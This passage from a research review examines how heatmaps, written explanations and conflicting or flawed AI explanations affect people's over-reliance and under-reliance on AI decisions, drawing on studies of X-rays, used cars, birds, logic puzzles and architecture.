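The other cases are wrong findings with comparatively good explanations and right findings with comparatively poor ones. In these cases, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heatmaps (p < .05) and by 3.9 points with heatmaps and text together (p = .06). Adding text therefore did not remove the heatmap's disadvantage, although the second drop was not quite significant.

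The paper does not say clearly what these falls are relative to. The same passage gives the combination's gain in matched cases as 4.3 points, whereas the combination beat no explanation by 6.3 points, so the baseline may be the average for each type of explanation. If so, clinicians did worse than usual with the combination in these cases, but the figures don't show how much better they would have done without it.

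Text alone showed no such fall, even though it led clinicians to accept more wrong findings when its content was good. This is probably because the unmatched cases also include correct findings with poor explanations, where clinicians' readiness to agree helped them and largely offset the harm from accepting wrong findings.

Kayser and colleagues also repeated the analysis with a correction for multiple comparisons. Some effects were no longer significant, but the combination's benefit in matched cases remained significant, so it is the more secure of their results on the combination.

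#### Why a heatmap might reduce the harm from text

Kayser and colleagues suggest that clinicians combine the visual and written information to judge whether the AI was right. For example, a doctor who reads about haze at the left lung base can check whether the heatmap marks that area. The heatmap could also have made the system look less competent, since clinicians ranked the heatmap-only system worst of the four. That would make them more cautious about every finding, including the correct ones.

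The ratings of individual explanations give some support to the idea that poor heatmaps serve as a warning. When clinicians correctly rejected a finding, they rated heatmaps with lower correctness scores as more useful. This pattern did not appear for text or for the combination, so it does not explain why the combination worked best in matched cases.

As in the tutoring task, seeing both explanations took little extra time. Clinicians spent 42.8 seconds on an X-ray with text and 43.1 seconds with text and a heatmap. But the heatmap clearly influenced their answers, perhaps because they could take it in at a glance. So the similar times in the tutoring experiment are only weak evidence that people there ignored one of the explanations.

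### Where pictures could still mislead more

In both experiments, people accepted more wrong decisions with text explanations than with visual ones, although the difference was negligible among the online participants in the tutoring task. This counts against the claim that pictures mislead more. Differences in measures, tasks, users and content could still explain why pictures seem more persuasive elsewhere.

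In the X-ray experiment, whether pictures or text had the larger effect depends on the measure. Clinicians responded more to the quality of a heatmap than to the quality of a text explanation. A good heatmap made them more willing to accept a finding and a poor one made them less willing. Text made them more willing, and its quality mattered less. But text had the larger effect on how many wrong decisions they accepted.

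A picture shows where something is, so it should matter most when people have to find something, as they did in the chocolate-factory and satellite-image experiments. The clinicians instead had to decide whether a particular finding was present, and the participants in the tutoring task had to classify a comment. A location helps only indirectly with such questions, whereas a sentence can give reasons for an answer. This difference between tasks is a plausible explanation, but it is untested because none of these researchers compared pictures and text across both kinds of task.

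People with relevant training may be better at recognising a bad visual explanation. A doctor, for example, knows that a red patch outside the lungs is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. In the tutoring task, highlights raised over-reliance by about 4 points among online participants and lowered it by about 2 among tutors. This fits the idea, but Chen and colleagues do not report testing whether the groups responded differently to highlights. The groups also differed in age, averaging 39 and 22. Training does not always help. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, hospital clinicians still followed the biased AI when its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features.

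The picture and the text gave different information in both experiments. The text about the X-rays could mention an abnormality's location, size and severity, and how certain the finding was, while the heatmap showed only a location. Text may have had more influence because it contained more claims, not because it was in words. A fairer test would compare a box on the left lung base with the sentence "Look at the left lung base". Until researchers run such tests, the results apply to typical heatmaps and typical written reasons, not to pictures and words in general.

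### Adding text to a picture raises trust

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, measured trust instead of reliance. They showed 128 online participants seven graphics, each explaining an AI prediction, including a heatmap of a faulty circuit board and charts of the factors behind a credit-risk model. Every participant saw each graphic once alone and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. The text described what the AI did, how to read the graphic and what the graphic meant in that case.

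Participants rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 5. The average was 3.76 with the graphic alone and 4.01 with the text, and the estimated increase in the statistical model was 0.26 points (p < .001). Trust rose for all seven graphics, and the increase was statistically significant for six. In an earlier run with 63 other people and texts by an older model, GPT-4o, the increase was 0.30 points.

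Truss and colleagues did not vary whether the prediction or the explanation was correct, so their study cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved. Some of that trust may have come from claims about accuracy rather than from the explanation of the graphic. The researchers had instructed the language model to mention improvements in accuracy where the source studies reported them, and the text for the circuit board stated that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That improvement is a good reason to trust such a system, but it does not show whether this particular prediction is right.

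Participants also rated their own understanding of the AI 0.35 points higher, and those whose ratings rose more tended to gain more trust. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the higher ratings could reflect either real understanding or an illusion of it. They did not test what participants had learned.

The X-ray experiment suggests that adding text to a heatmap can increase trust without increasing over-reliance. When clinicians ranked the four systems from 1 (best) to 4, the one with a heatmap and text had an average rank of 2.05, compared with 3.11 for the one with a heatmap alone. Yet the clinicians' accuracy on wrong findings differed by only about 1 point between the two.

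The results on trust also cannot show whether the effects of a picture and a text compound. Every participant saw the picture in both conditions, so trust was never measured with the text alone or with neither explanation.

### AI models as judges

Developers often use AI models to grade other models' answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect 14 of these judges in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. Their results are evidence about models, not people. The judges saw an image, a question and a proposed answer. They rejected 42.4% of wrong answers shown alone but only 29.7% of those that came with an ordinary written justification. On a separate set of everyday scenes, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers shown alone, 57.5% with a text, and 50.3% with a text and a red box around the object that the wrong answer named. Adding the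 box to the text thus raised acceptance of wrong answers by 7.2 points. Cai and colleagues did not test the box without the text, so it is unknown whether the two compound. They would do so only if the box alone added less than 7.2 points. With the text, the judges also rejected fewer right answers, 4.0% instead of 13.7%. As with the people in the tutoring task, written reasons made the models more likely to accept answers whether or not they were right.

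## When the picture and the text disagree

Chen and colleagues claim that people are more likely to question an AI decision when its visual and text explanations conflict. The idea is that a conflict might prompt a second look, while if a heatmap and a sentence both support a wrong diagnosis, neither gives the user a reason to doubt the other. None of the experiments below tests a heatmap that conflicts with a sentence about the same decision, but several test similar disagreements.

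### Modality conflict and its look-alikes

Modality conflict occurs when a visual explanation and a text explanation of the same decision point to different evidence or conclusions. It is easy to confuse with three other kinds of disagreement.

| Kind of disagreement | What disagrees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Modality conflict | The picture and the text for one decision | The heatmap marks the right lung, and the sentence describes haze in the left lung |
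| Self-contradiction | Two statements in one text | "There is haze throughout the left lung. The top of the left lung is clear." |
| Disagreement between AI systems | Two decisions | One system answers "pneumonia" and another answers "no pneumonia" |
| Conflict with the user's own view | The explanation and what the user believes | The sentence describes haze where the doctor sees healthy lung |

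Conflicts differ in what they reveal. If two systems give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one must be wrong. A text that contradicts itself must contain a false statement, and a careful reader can discover this without looking at the X-ray. A conflict with the user's own view may only show that the user is mistaken. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people respond to chatbot errors, also treats inconsistency and conflict with prior knowledge as separate triggers of doubt.

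Modality conflict reveals less than a contradiction between two decisions. Suppose the system correctly answers "pneumonia" for patient A, whose left lung base is diseased. The sentence describes haze at the left base, but the heatmap marks the right. The doctor might draw any of these conclusions:

- **The picture is wrong.** The doctor ignores the heatmap and accepts the diagnosis. For patient A, this is correct.
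- **The text is wrong.** The doctor assumes that the sentence has confused left and right, searches the right lung and finds nothing. This could lead the doctor to reject a correct diagnosis.
- **The decision is wrong.** The doctor reasons that a system with no consistent account of where the disease is probably hasn't found any.

Nothing in the conflict itself favours one of these over the others.

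### Photographs and specifications of used cars

The most relevant experiment is in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). Participants judged whether the asking price in each used-car listing was reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model.

The researchers queried the model three times about each car to separate advice based on the photographs from advice based on the specifications. One query included the asking price and up to four photographs. Another included the price and the specifications, such as mileage and year of registration. The third included everything, and its answer served as the AI's overall advice. Each time, the model answered "reasonable" or "overpriced" and gave a short written reason.

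The experiment therefore varies disagreement between separate predictions, not between explanations of one decision. "Modality" refers to the model's input, not the form of its explanation. Participants received the answer about the photographs in words and saw no heatmaps or boxes.

The 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria and had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. They each judged 16 listings, for which three automotive experts had established the right answers. The researchers divided participants into four groups of 60:

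- overall advice only
- overall advice and the two separate answers
- overall advice with a written reason
- overall advice and the two separate answers, each with a written reason

The photo-based and specification-based answers agreed for half the listings and disagreed for the other half. The researchers chose the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time in both halves. The advice was therefore no more likely to be right when the two answers agreed. The table combines the groups with and without written reasons.

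| Separate answers | Measure | Answers hidden (%) | Answers shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Over-reliance | 62.5 | 75.0 |
| Agree | Under-reliance | 29.2 | 20.0 |
| Disagree | Over-reliance | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| Disagree | Under-reliance | 31.2 | 30.6 |

People followed the advice more when they saw that the answers agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong, but seeing the answers disagree had almost no effect. This difference was significant (p < .001) and the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, which was that the separate answers would help most when they disagreed, by showing a conflict that the overall advice hid.

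When the answers agreed, showing people that agreement led them to accept 9.2 more of every 100 right AI decisions and 12.5 more of every 100 wrong ones. Accuracy on these listings still rose by 3.8 points because most of the AI's decisions were right. If those effects stayed constant, showing agreement would reduce accuracy for any system that was right less than about 58% of the time (12.5 ÷ (12.5 + 9.2)).

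An experiment that always showed people the separate answers could have overstated how well conflict works as a warning. In the table, over-reliance among people who saw those answers was 22 points lower when the answers disagreed than when they agreed. But there was already a 9-point gap when the answers were hidden, perhaps because the listings themselves differed, and nearly all the rest arose because visible agreement increased over-reliance.

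#### Why the visible conflict had no effect

Participants may not have known how to interpret the conflict, because the interface did not explain what a disagreement meant for the reliability of the advice. Mishra and colleagues also suggest that a conflict with the specifications may not have seemed very informative, because the photo-based answers tended to be "reasonable". The overall advice drew on both the photographs and the specifications, so participants could have assumed that the system had already resolved any conflict.

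The written reasons didn't help participants weigh the photographs against the specifications when the two conflicted. Each separate reason covered only one of them, and the researchers had instructed the model not to mention any conflict in the overall reason. A participant could read that the car looked well kept and that its mileage was high for the price, without learning which mattered more. Reasons reduced under-reliance overall from 30.1% to 25.4%, but they had no significant effect on over-reliance and did not make the conflict significantly more useful.

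Ignoring the conflict was also the right response, since the conflict did not predict errors. Participants received no feedback, so they could not have learned this during the task. The experiment cannot show whether people would use a conflict that did predict errors. It also cannot rule out a modest effect, because it included only 240 judgments of wrong advice with a visible conflict, too few to reliably detect a change in over-reliance of up to about 9 points in either direction. The researchers didn't record whether participants looked at the separate answers on each listing, although the response to agreement suggests that many did.

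### Explanations that contradict themselves

People do sometimes respond to an inconsistency within a text. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions. For each, participants saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system, with or without an explanation and links to sources. Half of the answers were right.

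The researchers prepared explanations of wrong answers to 12 questions, and three of the explanations happened to contradict themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Its explanation then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half.

| What came with the wrong answer | Participants who followed it (%) |
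|---|---|
| No explanation | 73.2 |
| Consistent explanation | 83.3 |
| Self-contradictory explanation | 69.7 |

Over-reliance was significantly lower with self-contradictory explanations than with consistent ones (p = .002), but only 3.5 points lower than with no explanation, a gap that could be due to chance. The contradiction seems mainly to have removed the extra over-reliance that an explanation would otherwise have caused.

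About 70% of people still followed an answer that the text beneath it contradicted. Kim and colleagues had expected that most people could notice the contradictions, since the explanations were short and needed no specialist knowledge. In written comments, 19 participants said they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself. The experiment does not show how many of the others missed the contradictions and how many noticed them but followed the answer anyway.

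These contradictions were more helpful than a typical conflict between picture and text would be, because they contained the right answer. Another explanation claimed that skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs, so anyone who noticed the contradiction could correct it. When a heatmap highlights one lung and the text describes the other, a doctor learns that they disagree but not which one is right.

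The researchers also didn't compare the contradictory explanations with otherwise identical consistent ones, so the three questions with contradictions may have been easier than the other nine. Because no explanation of a right answer contradicted itself, the experiment couldn't test whether contradictions cause under-reliance. The moral-judgment experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that this effect can be substantial. Contradictions in that experiment lowered agreement with correct verdicts far more than agreement with incorrect ones, although agreement with incorrect verdicts was already low.

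### Two models that argue for opposite answers

In an earlier experiment, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, gave people explanations from two AI models that disagreed. The 178 participants judged whether each of 20 hotel reviews was real or fake. All of them saw the prediction of a main model, which was wrong about eight of the reviews. One group saw only this prediction. Another also saw highlights on the words that supported it. A third saw the same highlights, followed by a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported that. (A fourth group saw highlights for and against the main model's answer.)

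Over-reliance on the main model was significantly lower with the dissenting explanation than with a single explanation (p < .001), and accuracy did not change significantly. Reingold and colleagues conclude that dissent reduces over-reliance without reducing accuracy. That sounds like a free benefit, but the two results together imply a cost. The main model was wrong about 40% of the reviews and right about 60%, so:

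accuracy = 0.4 × (1 − over-reliance) + 0.6 × (1 − under-reliance)

If accuracy stays exactly the same, a 15-point fall in over-reliance must come with a 10-point rise in under-reliance. People avoid more of the model's errors but also reject more of its right answers, and the two effects cancel out.

The choice of reviews made this almost inevitable. The researchers used only reviews on which the two models disagreed, including 12 that the main model got right. The second model's disagreement therefore could not help anyone tell the main model's right answers from its wrong ones.

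A comparison with 45 people who had no AI help supports this interpretation. Their agreement with the main model's predictions, which they never saw, was 0.115 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.34 among people who saw a single explanation, but about the same as without AI among those who also saw the dissenting explanation. One participant described consulting the AI briefly before going "with my own determination". A few people followed whichever model had highlighted more words.

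### Does conflict work as a warning?

A conflict between the picture and the text can protect people from wrong decisions only if they notice it and take it as a reason to doubt the decision, not just the explanation. They also have to do this more often when the decision is wrong than when it is right. According to Blanchard and colleagues, most studies of chatbot errors measure reliance but not the earlier steps. If a conflict has no effect on reliance, such a study can't show which step failed.

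To notice a conflict, a doctor has to compare both explanations, whereas some participants in the tutoring experiment may have used only one. Many people did not report the contradictions even when Park and colleagues asked them directly about errors. A mark on the wrong lung may be easier to spot than a contradiction in a paragraph, but only for someone who compares the mark with the text.

People can notice a bad explanation and dismiss it without doubting the AI's decision, as some participants did in the age-guessing experiment. It is unclear how often a conflict between picture and text makes them doubt the decision itself. Neither the satellite-image experiment, which paired one correctly placed mark with faulty reasoning, nor the X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues isolated the effect of such a conflict.

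Getting people to doubt wrong decisions more than right ones is the hardest condition to meet. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Lu, Wang and Yin asked 428 people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Participants saw answers from an AI model that judged 15 of the 20 reviews correctly, and most also saw a second opinion from another person. When the second opinion disagreed with the AI, people relied on the AI less, and the drop was similar whether the AI was right or wrong.

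In the researchers' statistical model, when a typical participant judged a typical review and the second opinion came from people who agreed with the AI about half the time, disagreement reduced reliance on right answers from about 87% to 72% and on wrong answers from about 79% to 59%. If such a second opinion contradicted all of 100 AI answers, 75 of them right, people would reject about 5 more wrong answers but also about 11 more right ones. In the experiment itself, where the second opinions contradicted only some of the answers, over-reliance fell, under-reliance rose, and accuracy did not change significantly. In a follow-up with 516 people, two of the four kinds of second opinion made accuracy significantly worse. Whether the researchers attributed the opinion to a person or to another AI made little difference.

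Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, found a similar trade-off with panels of AI models. Participants first predicted a person's income, whether someone would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They then saw the predictions of several AI models, each with a written explanation, and could change their answer. The table shows the results for panels of three when the participant initially disagreed with the majority.

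| Task | Panel | Kept own right answer when the majority was wrong (%) | Switched to the majority's answer when it was right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 21 | 90 |
| Income | Split | 60 | 46 |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 42 | 54 |
| Reoffending | Split | 75 | 31 |
| Dating | Unanimous | 32 | 59 |
| Dating | Split | 65 | 37 |

A split panel helped people keep right answers but also stopped them from correcting wrong ones. Final answers were no more accurate with a split panel than with a unanimous one, and on the income task they were significantly less accurate. People's confidence also fell after they saw a split panel. The comparison is imperfect because the unanimous and split panels concerned different cases.

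#### How strong a signal conflict would need to be

Even if visual and textual explanations conflict more often when a decision is wrong, users who reverse every decision with a conflict could introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose a system gets 75 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and its explanations conflict in 20% of the right decisions (15 cases) and 40% of the wrong ones (10 cases). Reversing all 25 of those decisions would correct 10 errors and introduce 15.

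In general, reversing every decision that has a conflict improves accuracy only if:

rate of conflict in wrong decisions ÷ rate of conflict in right decisions > number of right decisions ÷ number of wrong decisions

If a system is right 75% of the time, a conflict between the picture and the text justifies rejecting its decision only if such conflicts are more than three times as common in wrong decisions as in right ones. This threshold rises as the AI improves, reaching nine times for a system that is right 90% of the time. It would be lower where accepting a wrong decision does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

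A conflict between the heatmap and the written explanation is probably only a weak sign that the AI's decision is wrong, because Xiong and colleagues found current heatmaps unreliable. If heatmaps often highlight the wrong area even when the diagnosis and the written explanation are right, many conflicts will accompany correct decisions.

When the explanations conflict, users can look at the X-ray again instead of reversing the decision. In the invented example, this would improve accuracy if the doctor judged more than 15 of the 25 conflicting cases correctly. That depends on the doctor's skill with those cases, which may be harder than average for people as well as for the AI.

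A third experiment by Lu and colleagues, with 336 people, suggests that users may better judge when to doubt an AI if they choose when to seek a second opinion. Participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. Across everyone who had this option, over-reliance still fell and under-reliance still rose. But among those who asked at least once, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This did not happen when the second opinions usually disagreed, and the result may not apply to everyone because these participants chose to ask.

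## A correct decision with a flawed explanation

An AI system can give the right answer and a bad reason for it. Patient A has pneumonia at the base of the left lung, and the system correctly answers "pneumonia" but describes hazy density on the right. A doctor who notices the error has to decide whether to trust the diagnosis less because of it.

### What a user should conclude

A flawed explanation is evidence against a decision only if flaws are more common when the system is wrong. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 diagnoses right, and its explanations are flawed in 30% of the right cases and 80% of the wrong ones:

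| | Flawed explanation | Sound explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 24 | 56 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 16 | 4 |

A doctor who sees a flawed explanation is dealing with one of 40 cases, and the diagnosis is right in 24 of them. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

chance that the diagnosis is right, given a flaw = (0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 60%

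The flaw is a warning because it lowers the chance of a right diagnosis from 80% to 60%, but the diagnosis is still more likely to be right than wrong. A sound explanation would raise the chance to 93% (56 of 60).

If explanations are also flawed in 30% of the wrong cases, flaws accompany 24 right diagnoses and 6 wrong ones. That makes 80% of the diagnoses with flawed explanations right, the same as across all cases, so even a glaring flaw is no evidence about whether the diagnosis is right. This could happen if one component makes the diagnosis and another writes the text, and the second mixes up left and right equally often whether the diagnosis is right or wrong.

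Even if the decision has a 60% chance of being right, whether the user should reject it depends on the alternative. Rejecting a yes-or-no answer means choosing the opposite, which has a 40% chance of being right. If the question is which of 200 species a bird belongs to, the user has to choose among the other 199, and a beginner's guess will usually be much less likely to be right than the AI's answer.

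The doctor can also accept the diagnosis, discard the explanation and look for the disease again. People who fail to do this may reject a correct decision, make a mistake the explanation suggested, or learn something false that harms their later decisions.

### Rejecting right answers about birds

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2024) studied how 136 people identified birds with an AI's help. Participants came from birdwatching and conservation groups and an online panel, and a quiz on six birds divided them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each participant then identified 12 birds from photographs, first alone and again after seeing the AI's answer and explanation. The AI was right about six birds and wrong about six, and each group of six had three sound explanations and three flawed ones.

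There were two types of explanation, and each participant saw only one:

- **Text** described the bird. In one flawed case, the AI correctly identified a Cerulean Warbler but mentioned "a grey head", which that species doesn't have.
- **Example images** were the three training photographs that the model found most similar to the bird. When the AI correctly identified a Nashville Warbler, the images showed a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart. Participants did not see these names. Unlike a heatmap, example images don't mark where the evidence is.

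The researchers called an explanation correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even if the photograph showed a different species. This differs from how "correct" has been used so far, but the difference matters mainly when the AI is wrong.

The table covers cases in which the participant's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. It gives the percentage in which the participant switched to the AI's answer.

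| Participants | Type of explanation | Sound explanation (%) | Flawed explanation (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | Example images | 91 | 65 | .01 |
| Non-experts | Text | 89 | 86 | .68 |
| Experts | Example images | 56 | 40 | .10 |

(The rates for experts with text were 43% and 50%, but the paper contradicts itself about which belongs to sound explanations.)

Flawed images therefore raised the share of non-experts who rejected a right answer from 9% to 35%. They had little to gain from rejecting it, because they identified only about 6–8% of the birds on their own, whereas the AI was right half the time. Flaws were also equally common in right and wrong answers, so a flaw was no reason to doubt the answer. Across all AI answers, non-experts' final accuracy was 49.3% with sound images and 36.7% with flawed ones, compared with the 50% they would have scored by always copying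 the AI.

With text, non-experts' final accuracy was 48.8% when the explanation was sound and 42.9% when it was flawed. (An early version of the paper swaps the figures for text and images. A workshop summary of the text results, *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, has the text figures the right way round, and the group sizes confirm this.)

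Flawed images also helped experts resist wrong AI answers. When an expert's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the expert kept the right answer 57% of the time with flawed images but only 29% of the time with sound ones (p < .001). This 28-point gain looks larger than the 16-point loss on right AI answers. But with a more accurate system, experts would see more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so the loss could easily outweigh the gain.

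The researchers worded the explanations assertively ("This is definitely…"), tentatively ("This might be…") or neutrally. For both types of explanation, the wording had no significant effect on how often people switched to right answers or resisted wrong ones. This is consistent with the moral-judgment experiment by Park and colleagues, in which confident wording reduced reports of errors but did not change agreement with the verdict.

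#### A second analysis of the bird study

*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) examined the type of explanation and people's cognitive style, meaning whether they prefer information as words or as pictures. The paper almost certainly uses the same data as the bird study, since it has the same 136 participants (83 experts and 53 non-experts) and 66 photographs. Its agreement with the earlier results is therefore not a replication.

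Spitzer and colleagues conclude that example images can be more deceptive than text. They suggest that an inconsistent set of pictures is easier to notice than a subtle mistake in a sentence. That would explain the results for non-experts, but the flaws were not equally severe. At least two of the three photographs in a flawed set showed the wrong species, whereas a flawed text might contain only one wrong detail. The result also gives little support to the claim that misleading pictures are more persuasive than misleading text, because the flawed pictures in this study mostly discouraged people from accepting the AI's answer.

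The paper's description is not entirely clear, but the images in flawed sets seem to have been inconsistent in 90% of cases when the AI was right and 40% when it was wrong. If so, participants who made the obvious inference, that a mixture of species was a sign of error, would have rejected mostly correct answers.

The results on cognitive style are less certain. People with a more visual style switched to right AI answers more often (p = .019), but were also less likely to keep their own right answers when the AI was wrong (p = .049). The simplest interpretation is that they followed the AI more in general.

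People with a verbal style seemed to be affected most by flawed text. Their accuracy with the AI's help was 63.5% when the text was sound and 51.0% when it was flawed, compared with 50.0% and 44.1% for people with a visual style. But judging by the percentages, the verbal group seems to have had only about 16 people, which would make the drop 12 answers out of 96. The researchers also tested 18 hypotheses and treated p-values below .1 as significant, so one or two positive results would be expected by chance.

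### Mistakes on logic puzzles

A flawed explanation might also lead people to a wrong answer even when the AI's answer is right. Suppose an AI correctly says that 16 comes next in the series 2, 4, 8, but gives the reason as "the steps grow by two each time", when in fact the numbers double. Someone who trusts the reason more than the answer will add six to eight and choose 14.

*Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) tested misleading explanations on 22 master's students of AI. The students worked on 19 fairly hard logic puzzles. For each puzzle, a simulated version of ChatGPT gave an answer and an explanation, and the students then chose one of four options and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

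| AI answer | Sound explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 puzzles | 6 puzzles |
| Wrong | None | 6 puzzles |

The misleading explanations supported the AI's answer but gave an irrelevant or false reason. In one puzzle, participants had to find the odd one out in a list of words, and the AI correctly chose "flowers". It said the other words were colours, but they were the names of flowers.

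When the AI was right, students did significantly better with sound explanations than with misleading ones (p < .001). The effect was large. A randomly chosen student's accuracy with sound explanations would be higher than a randomly chosen student's accuracy with misleading ones about 79% of the time. The two conditions used different puzzles, but Cabitza and colleagues report that those with misleading explanations were easier, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap.

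#### Two versions of the "XAI halo effect"

The researchers call their result the "XAI halo effect", where XAI is short for explainable AI. The name comes from a familiar bias in which one trait of a person or thing colours people's view of its other traits. They describe the effect in two ways:

- People are so taken with the misleading explanation that they fail to check the AI's answer.
- The bad explanation makes people wary, so they discard the answer.

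Only the second version readily explains the mistakes. The AI's answer was right in these cases, so a student who accepted it without checking would also have been right, and only choosing a different option could lead to a mistake. A student could have done this without doubting the AI, by following the explanation to another answer, as in the number series. But the researchers designed the explanations to support the AI's answer, so this should have been uncommon.

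They also report that students stuck to their initial answers more after misleading explanations, which would favour the second version. However, the procedure they describe has no step where students record an initial answer, so it is unclear how they measured this.

Students could reasonably have been wary of answers with misleading explanations. The AI was right on 13 of 19 puzzles (68%), but on only 6 of the 12 with misleading explanations (50%). In another study the researchers were running with the same puzzles, people without AI got slightly more than half of them wrong. A student who recognised a bad explanation therefore had little reason to prefer the AI's answer to their own. Some of the lower accuracy may have come from a sensible policy of distrusting badly explained answers, which also helped students reject wrong ones.

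Students' confidence did not differ significantly between sound and misleading explanations (p = .086). Cabitza and colleagues take this as evidence that students didn't realise the explanations were misleading. But with only 22 students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Students who reject a bad explanation may also be as confident in their own answer as they would have been in the AI's.

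Misleading explanations harmed students in the bottom quarter for accuracy more than those in the top quarter (p = .04). The researchers conclude that weaker performers need more protection, but the comparison is partly circular because they ranked students by accuracy in the same experiment. Students harmed by the misleading explanations were therefore more likely to end up in the bottom quarter. Each quarter also contained only five or six students.

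### Learning the wrong rule

A person who accepts a correct decision may still remember the wrong reason for it. Suppose an AI correctly labels a building as Art Deco but gives its curling, plant-like ornament as the reason. Such ornament is typical of Art Nouveau, so a trainee who reads the explanation may mislabel the next building.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, call this kind of harm a "misinformation effect". The term comes from research on memory, where it refers to false information that changes how people remember an event. They asked 160 Americans to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone first read a description of the three styles and classified six buildings unaided. They then classified 12 more in one of four groups of 40:

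- no AI
- the AI's label alone
- the label with a correct explanation
- the label with a wrong explanation

GPT-4o generated both the labels, which were always right, and the wrong explanations, which mentioned features of one of the other styles. The researchers made sure that participants could not spot the errors just by comparing the explanations with the photograph. Finally, all participants classified six new buildings without AI and described each style in their own words. A language model scored these descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters.

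| Group | Accuracy during the main task (%) | Accuracy afterwards, without AI (%) | Change from first test (points) | Score for describing the styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8 | 51.3 | −2.9 | 57.2 |
| Label alone | 87.9 | 65.4 | +13.8 | 62.4 |
| Label and correct explanation | 92.5 | 72.5 | +13.7 | 60.0 |
| Label and wrong explanation | 86.0 | 63.3 | +11.2 | 54.6 |

Spitzer and colleagues' tests do not show that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone. On the final buildings, the group with wrong explanations did not score significantly lower than the group with correct ones (p = .085) or the group with labels alone (p = .356), and it did better than the group without AI. The researchers write that wrong explanations impaired this ability, but they also say that the data do not support their hypothesis about it.

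Much of the 9-point gap between the people who saw correct explanations and those who saw wrong ones seems to have existed from the start. Subtracting each group's improvement from its final accuracy gives first-test scores of about 59% for the correct-explanation group and 52% for the wrong-explanation group. Both groups then improved by similar amounts.

The researchers also emphasise that, after the AI was removed, accuracy fell most in the group with wrong explanations. It fell by 22.7 points in that group, compared with 22.5 points in the group with labels alone, so most of the drop reflects the loss of an AI that was always right.

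There is better evidence that wrong explanations affected how people described the styles. The group with wrong explanations scored 7.8 points lower than the group with labels alone (p = .046 after correction for multiple tests). It did not score significantly lower than the group with correct explanations (p = .104) or the group without AI (p = .241). So some people probably learned false things about the styles from the wrong explanations, but the harm was small and did not clearly carry over to new buildings.

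The harm could be greater in practice. Participants could reopen the correct descriptions of the styles at any time during the main task to check the AI's explanations, and the study took only about 15 minutes. A student who learns a subject from an AI for months may have no such descriptions to check and may see the same mistake many times.

#### Explanations that are partly wrong

Baer and colleagues tested smaller flaws by shifting heatmaps by different amounts. Their 200 participants saw jagged lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each line contained one peak or valley that determined its class, among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap was supposed to mark the deciding one, and it overlapped with the correct stretch of the line by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group.

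Participants practised on 20 lines and saw the AI's answer after each prediction. They then predicted its answers for 20 new lines, with heatmaps but without feedback. The AI classified every line correctly, so this too was a test of correct decisions with flawed explanations.

| Overlap between heatmap and relevant stretch | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0 |
| 85% | 62.5 |
| 70% | 54.4 |
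| 55% | 52.5 |

Guessing would give 50%, so people learned very little from heatmaps with a 70% overlap, although most of the marked area was in the right place. Reducing the overlap further made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% overlap was inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval runs from almost 15 points of harm to about 2 points of benefit.

Participants' results varied widely, which the averages don't show. Even with perfect heatmaps, some participants predicted the AI's answers very well while others did little better than chance. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than 75% right. Flawed heatmaps therefore seem to have prevented some people from finding the rule at all, rather than making everyone slightly worse at applying it.

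Partly wrong heatmaps almost stopped learning in this experiment, whereas people in the architecture study improved even with entirely wrong explanations. One likely reason is that participants in the architecture study had descriptions of the styles and could see the buildings. In the experiment with jagged lines, the heatmap was the only guide to which peak or valley mattered. If so, wrong explanations do the most damage to learning when people have no other source of information. However, the measures also differ, because Baer and colleagues tested whether people could predict the AI's answers with the heatmaps still on the screen, while the architecture study tested people without AI.

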